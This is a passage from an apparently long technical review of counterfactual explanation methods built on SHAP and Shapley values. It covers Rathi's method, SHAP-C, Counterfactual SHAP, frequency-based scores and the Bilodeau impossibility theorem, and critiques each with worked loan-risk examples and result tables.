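1. Compute the SHAP scores of the input for every class. A classifier has a separate output for each class, so a feature can have a positive score for P and a negative one for Q.
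2. Answer "why P?" with the features that have positive scores for P, and "why not Q?" with the features that have negative scores for Q.
3. Find the input's 50 nearest neighbours. For each neighbour, make a copy of the input and replace all the features that have negative scores for Q with the neighbour's values.
4. Keep the copies that the model assigns to Q. If there are none, try again with 100 neighbours, then 150, and so on.

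If the search fails altogether, the web tool that Rathi built around the method returns the nearest real data point in class Q.

Rathi's example comes from the iris dataset, which records the sepal length, sepal width, petal length and petal width of flowers from three species. The model put a flower with the measurements (4.4, 2.9, 1.4, 0.2), in centimetres, in class 0, and Rathi asked why it was not in class 1. According to the scores, petal width was the main reason for class 0 and petal length the main reason against class 1. The method returned eight counterfactuals. Seven changed only the petal length, to values between 3.0 and 4.0, and the eighth was identical to the original flower.

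A model cannot put the same flower in both class 0 and class 1, so either the program did not follow the published algorithm or the list contains an error. The other seven points have a different problem. In the iris data, every flower with petals at least 3 cm long has petals at least 1 cm wide. A flower with petals 4 cm long and 0.2 cm wide combines the petal length of one species with the petal width of another. Rathi's method produces such combinations for the same reason that a marginal value function does.

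Rathi ran the method on three datasets with four types of model: a support vector machine (SVM), a random forest, a neural network and a nearest-neighbour classifier.

| Data | Model | Counterfactuals | Already in the dataset | Average per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | SVM | 472 | 68 (14.4%) | 7.8 |
| Iris | Random forest | 446 | 151 (33.9%) | 7.4 |
| Iris | Neural network | 438 | 67 (15.3%) | 7.3 |
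| Iris | Nearest neighbour | 452 | 138 (30.5%) | 7.5 |
| Wine quality | SVM | 7,018 | 0 | 4.38 |
| Wine quality | Random forest | 9,781 | 209 (2.1%) | 6.11 |
| Wine quality | Neural network | 8,426 | 8 (0.1%) | 5.26 |
| Wine quality | Nearest neighbour | 6,746 | 71 (1.1%) | 4.21 |
| Mobile phones | SVM | 18,299 | 0 | 30.4 |
| Mobile phones | Random forest | 17,619 | 0 | 29.3 |
| Mobile phones | Neural network | 17,414 | 0 | 28.9 |
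| Mobile phones | Nearest neighbour | 22,933 | 30 (0.1%) | 19.1 |

Rathi judges the method successful when few of the generated points are already in the dataset, and concludes that it works best on the wine and phone data and with SVMs and neural networks. This is a poor measure, because a counterfactual that matches a real record is certain to be plausible but counts against the method. A program that filled in random numbers would get a nearly perfect result. The phone data have 21 features, so a mixture of two phones will almost never match a third, whether or not anyone could build it. Rathi calls the points "realistic" but does not report any test of this, their distance from the originals, or the number of features changed.

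The averages are not fully comparable either. Dividing the totals by the averages gives about 600 questions for three of the phone models but 1,200 for the nearest-neighbour classifier. Rathi does not compare the method with any other way of generating counterfactuals. He also describes Wachter and colleagues' technique as only theoretical so far, although they had run it on two datasets.

Even when every output is plausible, the method can change more features than necessary. In the loan model, both of our applicant's features have negative scores for acceptance, so the method replaces both. If past applicants had either both problems or neither, the only accepted application it can return is (0,0), even though clearing the debt alone would have been enough. Rathi also mentions that the closest counterfactual may not be among the points the method constructs. The method has no step that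 undoes needless changes. Researchers began adding one to such pipelines in 2024.

### Removing features in order of score

Ramon, Martens and colleagues also started from SHAP scores but changed one feature at a time. *A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) uses data in which each person has only a few of a huge number of possible features, such as films watched or Facebook pages liked. The first version of the paper, *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019), came out about half a year after Rathi's paper.

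In the running example, a model predicts that a user, Sam, is male because of the films he has watched. A counterfactual explanation is a set of films whose removal from Sam's list would change the prediction, such as "Die Hard", "Taxi Driver" and "Mission Impossible". The set should be minimal, so that removing only some of these films would not change the prediction.

The established way to find such sets was SEDC, an algorithm that David Martens and Foster Provost published in 2014 for explaining how a model classifies documents. It removes each feature separately and records how far the model's output falls. It then starts with the most effective removal, tries removing each other feature along with it, and continues expanding the best set found so far until the class changes. SEDC always finds a smallest possible set for a linear model, but it may not for other models. Every step requires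 a prediction for each remaining feature.

Ramon and colleagues proposed a shortcut called SHAP-C. It runs Kernel SHAP once, ranks the features by score, and removes them from the highest down until the class changes. LIME-C does the same with LIME's weights. On the loan model, SHAP-C would remove the debt first because it has the higher score. The risk would fall to 0.3, and SHAP-C would stop and return (0,1), the single change that the applicant can make.

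They compared the three methods on ten behavioural datasets and three text datasets, with one linear and one nonlinear model for each. For each model, they tried to explain up to 300 positive predictions. A method succeeded if it changed the class by removing no more than 30 features within five minutes. Kernel SHAP and LIME each used 5,000 altered inputs, and SEDC stopped after 50 steps.

On the linear models, the average success rates were 99.3% for SEDC, 98.6% for LIME-C and 97.3% for SHAP-C. On the nonlinear models, they were 88.7%, 92.7% and 90.6%, respectively. The table gives four of the nonlinear results, with the methods in the same order.

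| Data | Predictions explained (%) | Median features removed | Median seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Movies | 99 / 100 / 100 | 1 / 2 / 2 | 0.09 / 0.63 / 1.11 |
| Facebook likes | 70 / 94 / 90 | 4.5 / 4 / 4.4 | 0.17 / 0.39 / 0.95 |
| LibimSeTi (a dating site) | 77 / 91 / 90 | 2.5 / 3 / 3 | 0.84 / 0.71 / 1.18 |
| Fraud | 100 / 100 / 75 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.02 / 0.65 / 0.05 |

SEDC fails mostly because it is limited to 50 steps. In some nonlinear models, removing any single feature leaves the output unchanged, so SEDC has to pick its first feature at random and can waste many steps. Štrumbelj and Kononenko showed that Shapley scores avoid this problem, which gives SHAP-C an advantage on such models. SEDC is usually faster, but it takes longer the more features it has to remove. On the dating data, a quarter of its searches took 3.5 seconds or more, while three quarters of SHAP-C's took under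 1.4 seconds.

On the fraud data, SHAP-C failed for a quarter of the nonlinear model's predictions because every score came out as zero. Ramon and colleagues suspected the random sampling, and increasing the number of samples from 5,000 to 7,000 solved the problem. They had also kept the software's default penalty, which favours scores of zero and may have contributed.

The scores help identify which features to remove. Changing the nonlinear model's prediction for a dating profile took a median of 22 removals when features were chosen nearly at random, compared with 3 for SHAP-C. But LIME-C, which doesn't rely on Shapley's axioms, did about as well as SHAP-C, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer Shapley scores for this purpose.

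The review *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) credits neither Rathi's method nor SHAP-C with proximity, plausibility, sparsity, diversity or feasibility. This seems right for Rathi's method, but SHAP-C deserved credit for sparsity, since it typically removed three features from dating profiles with more than 200.

SHAP-C also has a more basic limit: it can only remove features. On Flickr data, where people had an average of three active features, all three methods explained only 29% of the nonlinear model's predictions. With so few features, SEDC could try nearly every subset, so most of these people probably had no counterfactual that could be reached by removing features. Removal also has no obvious meaning for features such as income, because every applicant has some income value.

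Unlike Rathi's method, none of these three lets the user choose the other class. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (Vermeire and Martens, 2020) added this option to SEDC. The method divides an image into segments and removes segments until the model assigns the image to a class the user has named. In the version without a named class, removing parts of a picture of a warplane changed the predicted class to "wing". Vermeire and Martens prefer such explanations to a SHAP or LIME ranking because a ranking does not show how many of the top segments must be removed to change the class.

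### Important for the score, irrelevant to the decision

SHAP-C assumes that the features with the highest scores are the ones that will change the decision. In January 2020, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, showed that this can be false even when the scores are exact. Their first example is a system with three features, each equal to 1, that takes an action if the following output is at least 1:

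A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃.

The output is 22. Compared with a reference point of all zeros, the Shapley values are 6 for A₁, 6 for A₂ and 10 for A₃. A₃ therefore ranks as the most important feature, although it never affects the decision. If A₁ or A₂ is present, the output is at least 1 even without A₃, and if both are absent, A₃ adds nothing. The only minimal counterfactual removes both A₁ and A₂.

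SHAP-C would remove A₃ first, lowering the output to 2, then one of the other two features, lowering it to 1, and then the last. It would report all three features, including A₃, which is not needed to change the decision. SEDC removes features in the same order, because removing A₃ also produces the largest immediate fall in the output. Fernández-Loría and colleagues address this by testing every subset of the features found and keeping the smallest one that changes the decision. This is practical for a handful of features, but 30 features have over a billion subsets.

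Scoring the decision instead of the output changes the scores in the example to 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which correctly rules out A₃. But these scores don't show whether the system would change its decision if one of the other two features were removed, or only if both were. The loan model has the same ambiguity. Debt and missed payments each score 0.5 for the decision at a threshold of 0.5, where either change is enough, and also at 0.25, where the applicant needs both.

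Fernández-Loría and colleagues found a real case of this in Lending Club data. They trained a logistic regression on loans with a 13% interest rate and simulated a lender that rejects applications with a default risk above 23%. For one rejected applicant, they allowed only the loan amount and income to change, each to its average. Each had a SHAP score of 0.5, and changing either one was enough for approval. When they lowered the threshold by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes, but the scores stayed the same.

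A feature can even score zero for the decision and still be able to change it alone. In another of their examples, the output is

A₁ + A₂ − 2A₁A₂ − A₁A₃ − A₂A₃ + 3A₁A₂A₃,

and again the system acts if this is at least 1. With all three features present, the output is exactly 1, and removing any one of them lowers it to 0. Yet the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The third feature reverses the decision in one direction when it joins A₁ or A₂ alone and in the other direction when it joins both, so its contributions cancel out. Rathi's method, applied to these scores, would change A₁ and A₂ together and never consider A₃, although any single change would do.

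Something similar to these cancellations also occurred in a test on a charity's mailing data. Fernández-Loría and colleagues multiplied one model's estimate of whether a household would donate by another's estimate of how much, and mailed the households with the highest results. For one household, the average size of past gifts had a negative SHAP score in the second model but appeared in all six counterfactual explanations they found for the decision to send the letter. This comparison is less direct than the constructed example because the SHAP score was for the predicted amount, not the decision.

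These results do not make the scores wrong. If a lender uses the predicted risk to set an interest rate, every change in the prediction matters to the borrower, and a feature like A₃ may matter most. But Fernández-Loría and colleagues themselves say that importance scores were not designed to explain decisions. When the decision is yes or no, a high score does not mean that an applicant must change that feature to get a different decision, or that changing it would be enough.

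The counterfactuals that Fernández-Loría and colleagues generated also have weaknesses. One explanation for a rejected $28,000 loan is that the amount is too large, but the method only tested lowering it by $16,122, to the average in the data. A smaller reduction might have been enough. Another explanation changes income and the lower bound of the applicant's credit-score range but not the upper bound, although the two bounds cannot move separately. The explanations also depend on the replacement values as much as Shapley scores do. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues replaced each feature with the value they would expect for a similar approved applicant, the loan amount no longer appeared in the explanations, and low income became the only explanation for three of the four applicants they examined.

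### Using the scores only to narrow the search

A more cautious approach uses SHAP scores to guide the search for counterfactuals and the model's output to check each candidate. De Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2026), in *P2CE*, search a grid of possible changes, one feature at a time. At each stage they estimate the best output that changes to the remaining features could achieve, by taking the current output and replacing each remaining feature's SHAP score with that feature's highest score in a large dataset. If the estimate falls below the threshold, they abandon that part of the grid. Unlike Rathi's method and SHAP-C, *P2CE* also rejects any counterfactual that an outlier detector finds implausible.

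They tested the method on 50 people from each of three datasets. For a neural network trained on Taiwanese credit card data, the method took 0.8 seconds on average, compared with 119 seconds for MAPOCAM, the older search it is based on. The share of outliers was 1%, compared with 11% for MAPOCAM and 93% for DiCE, a popular generator that does not use SHAP. This comparison somewhat favors the method, because the detector used to evaluate the results was a stronger version of the one used in its search.

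The estimate can still cause the search to discard good counterfactuals. In the loan example, let the output be 1 minus the risk, so the applicant has 0.1 and needs 0.5. Relative to (0,0), debt scores −0.45 and missed payments −0.35, and the highest score either can have is 0. Suppose the search considers debt first and tries leaving it unchanged. It estimates that clearing the missed payments would give 0.1 + 0.35 = 0.45, which is below 0.5, so it abandons that option. The actual output for (1,0) is 0.6, which is high enough, because missed payments lower the output more when the applicant also has debt.

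De Oliveira and colleagues include this error as a residual term in their derivation but omit it from the estimate, arguing that it is small when few features change. In this example, the residual is 0.15 even though only one feature changes and the scores are exact. The search would still find (0,1), the application with the debt cleared.

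## Counterfactuals as the comparison, 2021 to 2023

Rathi's method and SHAP-C start from Shapley scores and search for a counterfactual. Counterfactual SHAP works in the opposite direction. Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, first collect counterfactuals for an input and then use them as the background data for its scores. They keep Shapley's rule and the marginal value function and change only the reference points:

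v(S) = E[f(xₛ, X′ᵣ)], with X′ drawn from the counterfactuals of x.

As before, S contains the features that are present and R the rest. In the loan example, the applicant (1,1) has two counterfactuals that differ from the applicant in one feature, (0,1) and (1,0). If both have equal weight, the payoffs are as follows.

| Features present | Risk, rest from (0,1) | Risk, rest from (1,0) | Average |
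|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| M | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| D and M | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

Debt adds 0.30 and missed payments add 0.25, whichever comes first, so these are their scores, and they sum to 0.9 − 0.35 = 0.55. Clearing the debt would lower the risk by 0.6. Debt scores half of that because it differs from the applicant's value in only half of the counterfactuals. The counterfactuals need not be weighted equally, and *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You, 2024) later replaced the equal weights with a joint distribution that links inputs to counterfactuals.

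If the counterfactuals lie close to the threshold, the scores add up to roughly the amount by which the applicant missed it. This total is easier to interpret than the distance from an average over all past applicants.

### Why training data answer another question

Merrick and Taly compared a Lending Club borrower both with all applications and with accepted applications only, and the two comparisons gave the borrower's features different Shapley values. Changing the comparison group, or background, can even reverse the sign of a feature's value.

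In the linear model from earlier, the risk is 0.5 − 0.01 × income + 0.1 × missed payments, with income in thousands of pounds. The average applicant earns £30,000 and has missed one payment. Someone who earns £40,000 and has missed five payments has a risk of 0.6, so the bank refuses. Compared with the average applicant, missed payments score 0.4 and income scores −0.1, because this person earns more than average. But the bank would accept an otherwise identical person who earned £50,000, or one who had missed four payments. With those two as the background, income and missed payments score 0.05 each.

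Both sets of scores are correct. The first explains why this person is riskier than a typical applicant, which a developer may want to know. The second explains why the bank refused this person and accepted others much like them.

Albini and colleagues compare their method with three standard backgrounds: all the training records, the records with the other actual outcome (such as borrowers who repaid), and the records for which the model makes the other prediction. The last two leave out people who were refused for the same reasons. But each background is the same for every applicant, so an applicant with a new account and no mortgage may be compared with homeowners who have banked there for decades.

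*Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2021) also fits the reference points to the person asking, but uses decision theory to choose them based on that person's goals and knowledge. Albini and colleagues object that this gives no concrete guidance on how to select the points or turn the scores into actions. Their own rule is easier to automate, but it assumes that everyone who asks wants the decision reversed.

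Once the counterfactuals are fixed, the scores satisfy all four axioms, but the procedure as a whole does not satisfy additivity, because the background depends on the model. If a bank adds two models together, the combined model may accept different applications than either original does, so the scores from the two models need not add up to the scores from the combined one. Albini and colleagues accept this as a necessary consequence of fitting the comparison to the model. Additivity also fails when the background is all the applications a model accepts.

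### Which way to move a feature

A positive score means that a feature raises the risk relative to the background, but the applicant can't tell from the score whether to increase or decrease that feature. The right direction is obvious for debt but may not be for the number of open accounts. A bank could distrust both a customer with one account and a customer with fourteen, and the two might get the same score even though the first needs to open accounts and the second needs to close some.

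Counterfactual SHAP therefore gives each feature a derived trend,

τᵢ = sign(E[X′ᵢ] − xᵢ).

A feature's trend is +1 if its average value across the counterfactuals is higher than the applicant's value, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if the two are equal. In the loan example, both features average 0.5 across the two counterfactuals and the applicant has 1 for each, so both trends are −1.

Averaging counterfactuals can produce bad advice when they lie on both sides of the original value. Suppose a bank grants small loans up to £5,000 and secured loans above £20,000, but refuses an applicant who asks for £10,000. If the counterfactuals are loans of £4,000 and £22,000, their average is £13,000 and the trend is +1, which means asking for more. But the bank would also refuse £13,000, and the applicant could reach an approved amount with a smaller change by asking for less.

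### Testing the scores as advice

To compare backgrounds, Albini and colleagues measure how useful a set of scores is to someone who wants a different decision. They imagine a person who changes their features as the explanation suggests until the model's decision changes, and they record how far the features have to move. The explanation's "counterfactual-ability" is the negative of this distance.

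The calculation depends on assumptions about how the person behaves. The person changes only the k features with the highest positive scores and moves each in the direction of its trend. They also divide their effort among the features in fixed proportions, however far they have to go. Albini and colleagues measure the changes in quantiles, where a value's quantile is the share of training records at or below it. For the chosen features,

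Q(x′ᵢ) − Q(xᵢ) = λ rᵢ τᵢ,

where rᵢ is the feature's share of the effort and λ grows until the decision changes. In the main test, rᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1, because people differ in what they find easy to change. In another version, it is the feature's score.

For example, someone with r = 0.5 for income and r = 1 for missed payments rises 5 percentile points in income for every 10 they fall in missed payments. If the bank accepts them after a rise of 10 points and a fall of 20, the cost is 0.3. If no point along the line changes the decision, the cost is infinite.

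They used three datasets: home equity credit lines (HELOC, 23 features), Lending Club loans (20 features) and wine quality (11 features). For each, they trained an XGBoost model, an ensemble of decision trees, and computed exact scores with TreeSHAP. The counterfactuals for each case were the 100 nearest training records with the other prediction. Because these records are real, they are plausible by construction. The test covered up to 4,000 rejected cases per dataset.

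Albini and colleagues compare Counterfactual SHAP with each rival by taking the share of cases in which it led to an easier change and subtracting the share in which it led to a harder one. They conclude that it beat all three rival backgrounds on every dataset. Their detailed results are less uniform against the strongest rival, the background made up of records with the other prediction.

| Features the person may change | HELOC | Lending Club | Wine |
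|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −7.8 | +7.9 |
| 2 | +3.7 | +1.6 | +15.3 |
| 3 | +6.3 | +5.0 | +15.2 |
| 4 | +5.1 | +9.8 | +12.0 |
| 5 | +6.4 | +17.1 | +9.7 |

The figures are percentage points. If there were no ties, +6.4 would mean a lower-cost change for 53.2% of applicants and a higher-cost one for 46.8%, not a 6.4% fall in cost. The measure can't distinguish small reductions in cost from large ones. The two losses are for people who change only their top-ranked feature, the simplest way to act on a list of scores.

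The method worked best with between 10 and 100 neighbours. With a single neighbour, it did worse than the same rival method by 31.7 points on HELOC when five features could change, and by 28.0 points on Lending Club when one could. The conclusions changed little when Albini and colleagues divided effort in proportion to the scores or used a different formula for the total cost. The changed inputs also lay in denser regions of the data than those produced with the other backgrounds. Finding the neighbours added almost nothing to the running time, which was about 0.6 milliseconds per explanation on HELOC.

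### How far the measure favours the method

Albini and colleagues choose neighbours by summing quantile differences, and the test's main cost measure is also a sum of quantile differences. This gives an advantage to backgrounds chosen to be close by that standard.

Counterfactual SHAP also took its directions from trends derived separately for each case, while the other backgrounds used one direction per feature for all cases, based on the feature's correlation with the outcome in the training data. Any advantage it showed could therefore come from better scores or better directions. Every method would need the same directions to separate the two effects.

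The wine results suggest that the directions matter. The training data contain 3,428 wines, so 1,000 neighbours must include a large part of those with the other prediction, and the two methods' scores should be close. But with 1,000 neighbours and five features, Counterfactual SHAP did 37.0 points worse than the other method, most likely because the two took their directions from different rules.

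Even so, the measure's bias does not guarantee that the method wins, as its losses in the table show. The measure's assumptions about people are harder to defend. The experiment had no human participants, and the imagined person can change any feature, including past payments. The measure also does not account for features that change together in real life. Albini and colleagues state that they do not claim to predict how people use explanations.

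Albini and colleagues also did not compare scores with giving the person a counterfactual directly. If the person can make any change, the smallest one that alters the prediction is by definition the nearest counterfactual, so no list of scores can lead to a smaller one. Their reason for using scores is that a single counterfactual leaves people no choice and a long list of them is too much to read. This is a fair argument, but they measured neither choice nor reading effort.

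The results may also depend on how the counterfactuals are generated. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compared several backgrounds and generated its counterfactuals with DiCE instead of taking them from real records. No background was best on every measure, and the fully counterfactual scores were unstable and spread over many features.

A theoretical result supports using imperfect counterfactuals in integrated gradients, a related method that scores features by adding up the model's slopes along a straight line from a reference point to the input. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which concerns medical models, shows that the scores from an available reference point differ from those from an ideal counterfactual by at most a constant times the distance between the two points. Moving the reference point closer to the ideal one therefore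 lowers the worst possible error, though not always the actual error.

### Counting how often a feature changes

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler way to turn counterfactuals into scores. It generates several counterfactuals and scores each feature by the fraction of them in which its value differs from the original. If the counterfactuals are (0,1) and (1,0), debt and missed payments each score 0.5.

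They based this on two properties they thought a good explanation should have. A feature's value is necessary for a decision to the extent that changing it alone changes the decision. It is sufficient to the extent that the decision stays the same when the feature keeps its value and the others change. Our applicant's Shapley scores for the decision were the same at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.25, but these properties differ between the two. Each feature is necessary but not sufficient at 0.5, and sufficient but not necessary at 0.25.

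Mothilal and colleagues measured a feature's necessity by using a program to search for up to eight different counterfactuals that changed only that feature, and recording the fraction it found. They measured sufficiency by fixing the feature, letting the program change the others, and recording how much its success rate fell. The two programs they used were Wachter and colleagues' method, restarted from random points, and DiCE, which favors counterfactuals that differ from one another. They applied both tests to the three features that SHAP and LIME ranked highest, on 200 random cases per dataset.

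On the German Credit data, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50%, and their necessity was often below 30%. Changing the other 17 features together produced nearly all the requested counterfactuals. Sufficiency was close to zero on German Credit and on the Adult income data, because the programs found counterfactuals just as easily with a top feature fixed. Lending Club assigns each loan a grade based on credit scores and other information. This grade dominated the rankings in the company's data, but even its sufficiency was below 20%.

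These results fit Fernández-Loría and colleagues' examples, but the comparison is harsh. It sets one feature against as many as seventeen, and a feature with only two possible values can supply at most one new counterfactual, so its necessity can't exceed 1/8 when the program has to find eight. Higher-ranked features did generally have higher necessity, so the rankings gave some information.

The frequency scores often disagreed with SHAP and LIME. On German Credit, the two features DiCE changed most often in 98% of cases were the number of existing credits and the number of people the applicant had to support, but LIME ranked them 13th and 18th on average. The correlation between DiCE's frequency scores and those of SHAP or LIME was below 0.25, and became negative when DiCE generated more counterfactuals.

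The disagreement arises partly because counting treats every change as equal, however small. Mothilal and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with a model that returns 1 if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, and a data point where x₁ and x₂ are both 1.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Frequency, Wachter and colleagues' method | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Frequency, DiCE | 1.00 | 0.98 |

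Lowering x₁ by 0.12 is enough alone to change the output, and so is lowering x₂ to 0.49. But the frequencies imply that Wachter and colleagues' method changed both inputs in at least 95% of its counterfactuals. So how often the search program adjusted a feature shows very little about whether that feature mattered.

The choice of method also affected what a reader would conclude about a neural network that predicted hospital admissions from 222 features. LIME ranked patients' complaints highly and demographic features such as race and gender lower, so an auditor using it alone might have judged the model fair. SHAP and the DiCE frequencies gave the demographic features more importance. SHAP and LIME had agreed well on smaller datasets but had almost no correlation here.

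### When counting and Shapley's rule agree

In *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023) examine when frequency scores and Counterfactual SHAP give the same answer, given that both start from the same counterfactuals. Before comparing them, they apply Shapley's rule to the decision instead of the model's output, so that the scores always add up to 1. For the frequency scores, they give each counterfactual one unit of credit, divided equally among the features it changes.

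The two methods can still disagree. Take a model with six features and the decision

F = x₁ and (x₂ or (x₃ and x₄)).

All six features are 1, so F is 1. A counterfactual sets the first five to 0 and leaves x₆ unchanged. Counting the changes gives 1/5 to each of the five changed features, including x₅, which the model doesn't use.

For the Shapley scores, F can be written as a sum of unanimity games:

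F = x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄ − x₁x₂x₃x₄.

Each term's credit splits equally among its members. The first feature gets 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 = 7/12, the second gets 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/12, and the third and fourth get 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 each. The remaining two features get nothing.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley's rule on the decision | 7/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 | 0 |
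| Equal shares | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0 |

Unnecessary changes of this kind are common when the counterfactuals are real records. If the postcode flag always matches debt, an accepted neighbour without debt will also lack the flag. Counting the changes attributes half the change to the flag, while Shapley's rule with a marginal value function attributes none to it.

The 2023 paper proves that the disagreement disappears if every counterfactual is "maximally sparse", meaning that no smaller set of its changes would flip the decision. Suppose a counterfactual changes c features. Features in a coalition keep their original values, and the rest take the counterfactual's values. The empty coalition is then the counterfactual, with a payoff of 0. Because all c changes are needed to flip the decision, restoring any one of them brings back the original decision and raises the payoff to 1.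 In any order in which features join the coalition, the first of the c features contributes 1 and every other feature contributes 0. Each of the c features comes first among them in 1/c of the orders, so each scores 1/c, the same as its equal share. With several counterfactuals, both methods average these results, so they still agree.

The shares can also be equal when some changes are unnecessary. If a decision flips once any two of three features change, a counterfactual that changes all three gives each feature a share of 1/3 by symmetry. Albini and colleagues define a weaker condition to cover such cases, but in practice it amounts to requiring equal Shapley scores.

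They also extend the theorem to other measures of voting power, including the Banzhaf value, which considers combinations of voters instead of orders. The Banzhaf extension needs a correction because, with three necessary changes, each feature is decisive in only a quarter of the combinations, so the shares equal 1/3 only after being rescaled to sum to 1.

The theorem does not determine which sparse counterfactual to use. In the example with six features, the smallest sets of changes that flip the decision are x₁ alone, x₂ with x₃, and x₂ with x₄. The paper instead lists x₁ with x₂, and x₁ with x₃ and x₄, but those are the smallest sets that preserve the original decision when their values are held fixed. Both methods give x₁ a score of 1 if the counterfactual changes only x₁, and a score of 0 if it changes x₂ and x₃. When the counterfactuals are sparse and only the decision matters, Shapley's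 rule therefore gives the same scores as counting, and those scores depend entirely on the choice of counterfactuals.

Scoring features by the model's output instead of its decision preserves more information. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens, 2023) presents CounterShapley, which divides the difference in output between an input and one counterfactual among the changed features. In the paper's example, a 20-year-old credit card applicant with a salary of $1,200 would be accepted at age 28 with a salary of $4,000, as the output would rise from 0.2 to 0.95. Both changes are necessary, so scores based on the decision would be equal, but CounterShapley assigns 53.3% of the increase to salary and 46.7% to age.

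They also offer a faster greedy method, which makes the most effective remaining change at each step and credits the changed feature with the result. With a threshold of 0.25, this method would clear our applicant's debt first, crediting debt with 0.6 of the fall in risk and missed payments with the remaining 0.2. CounterShapley would give them the usual 0.45 and 0.35.

### What trimming did to real explanations

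In 2023, Albini and colleagues tested the effect of each adjustment on the HELOC, Lending Club and Adult datasets, again with XGBoost models and 100 nearest neighbours. They compared the feature rankings for 1,000 cases using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

| Adjustment | Kendall's tau between rankings before and after |
|---|---|
| Dividing each counterfactual's credit equally | 0.97 to 0.99 |
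| Trimming counterfactuals, frequency scores | 0.03 to 0.77 |
| Trimming counterfactuals, Shapley scores | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| Scoring the decision instead of the output, untrimmed | 0.89 |
| Scoring the decision instead of the output, trimmed | 0.94 to 0.97 |

Trimming a counterfactual means undoing its unnecessary changes until it is maximally sparse. Trimming changed the frequency rankings most, as expected, because Shapley's rule already gives little or no credit to changes that have little effect. After trimming, Shapley scores for the full output ranked the features almost exactly as counting did. The different Shapley methods performed about equally well on necessity, sufficiency and counterfactual-ability, while the frequency methods differed considerably. Albini and colleagues therefore warn against using frequency to explain a model unless the counterfactuals are sparse.

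To trim a counterfactual, they undid its changes one at a time and searched through the combinations that still gave the other decision, keeping the result that required the least change. The search abandons a combination as soon as it fails, so it can miss a single change that works if every larger combination leading to it fails. For example, in Fernández-Loría and colleagues' last constructed example, removing the third feature alone reverses the decision, but removing it together with either of the other two does not.

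Trimming also gives up the main advantage of using neighbours, which is that an accepted neighbour is a real person. A trimmed neighbour combines some of that person's values with the applicant's, and the result may not match anyone real. On Lending Club, the Shapley methods differed most in plausibility, a difference that Albini and colleagues attribute to sparsity.

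## Whether the scores tell people what to change: theorem, credit data and user experiments, from 2022

Albini and colleagues designed Counterfactual SHAP for people who want a different decision, but many people use ordinary SHAP scores for this. They take a high score to mean that changing the feature would change the prediction, and a score near zero to mean that it wouldn't. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (preprint 2022, *PNAS* 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that neither inference is reliable for flexible models such as neural networks. They quote research on cancer trials that made the second inference, taking Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

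### A test no better than guessing

Suppose someone has the scores for one input and wants to know how the prediction would change if one feature moved within a certain range around its current value. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a choice between two hypotheses, such as "the prediction rises with the feature" and "the prediction falls with the feature". A test is any rule that converts the scores into a probability of rejecting the first hypothesis.

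A test's specificity is the probability that it keeps the first hypothesis when that hypothesis is true. Its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the first hypothesis when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case among all the models that fit the hypothesis. Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, and someone who always rejects gets a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. However a person guesses, the two add up to 1. According to the theorem, no test based on the scores can do better:

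specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

The theorem applies to scoring methods that are complete (another name for efficient) and linear. Linearity here is a weak form of additivity. If a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score must equal the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

The feature must also be able to vary continuously over the range in question, and some of the background data must lie outside it. Finally, for each hypothesis, the set of possible models must include models that behave as the hypothesis describes within the range and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks with piecewise-linear units can meet this last condition.

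For example, a bank's model might use only income. The applicant earns £30,000, the reference income is £50,000, and the applicant wants to know how changing their income by up to £5,000 would affect the prediction. Because income is the only feature, efficiency requires its score to equal the whole gap between the predictions at those two incomes. The table gives the risks predicted by three possible models, each linear between the incomes shown.

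| Model | Risk at £25,000 | Risk at £30,000 | Risk at £35,000 | Risk at £50,000 | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

Earning £5,000 more lowers the applicant's risk under model A and raises it under model B, but income has a score of 0.20 in both. Models A and C make the same predictions for incomes between £25,000 and £35,000, but their income scores have opposite signs. The score depends on the prediction at £50,000, which is irrelevant to the applicant's question.

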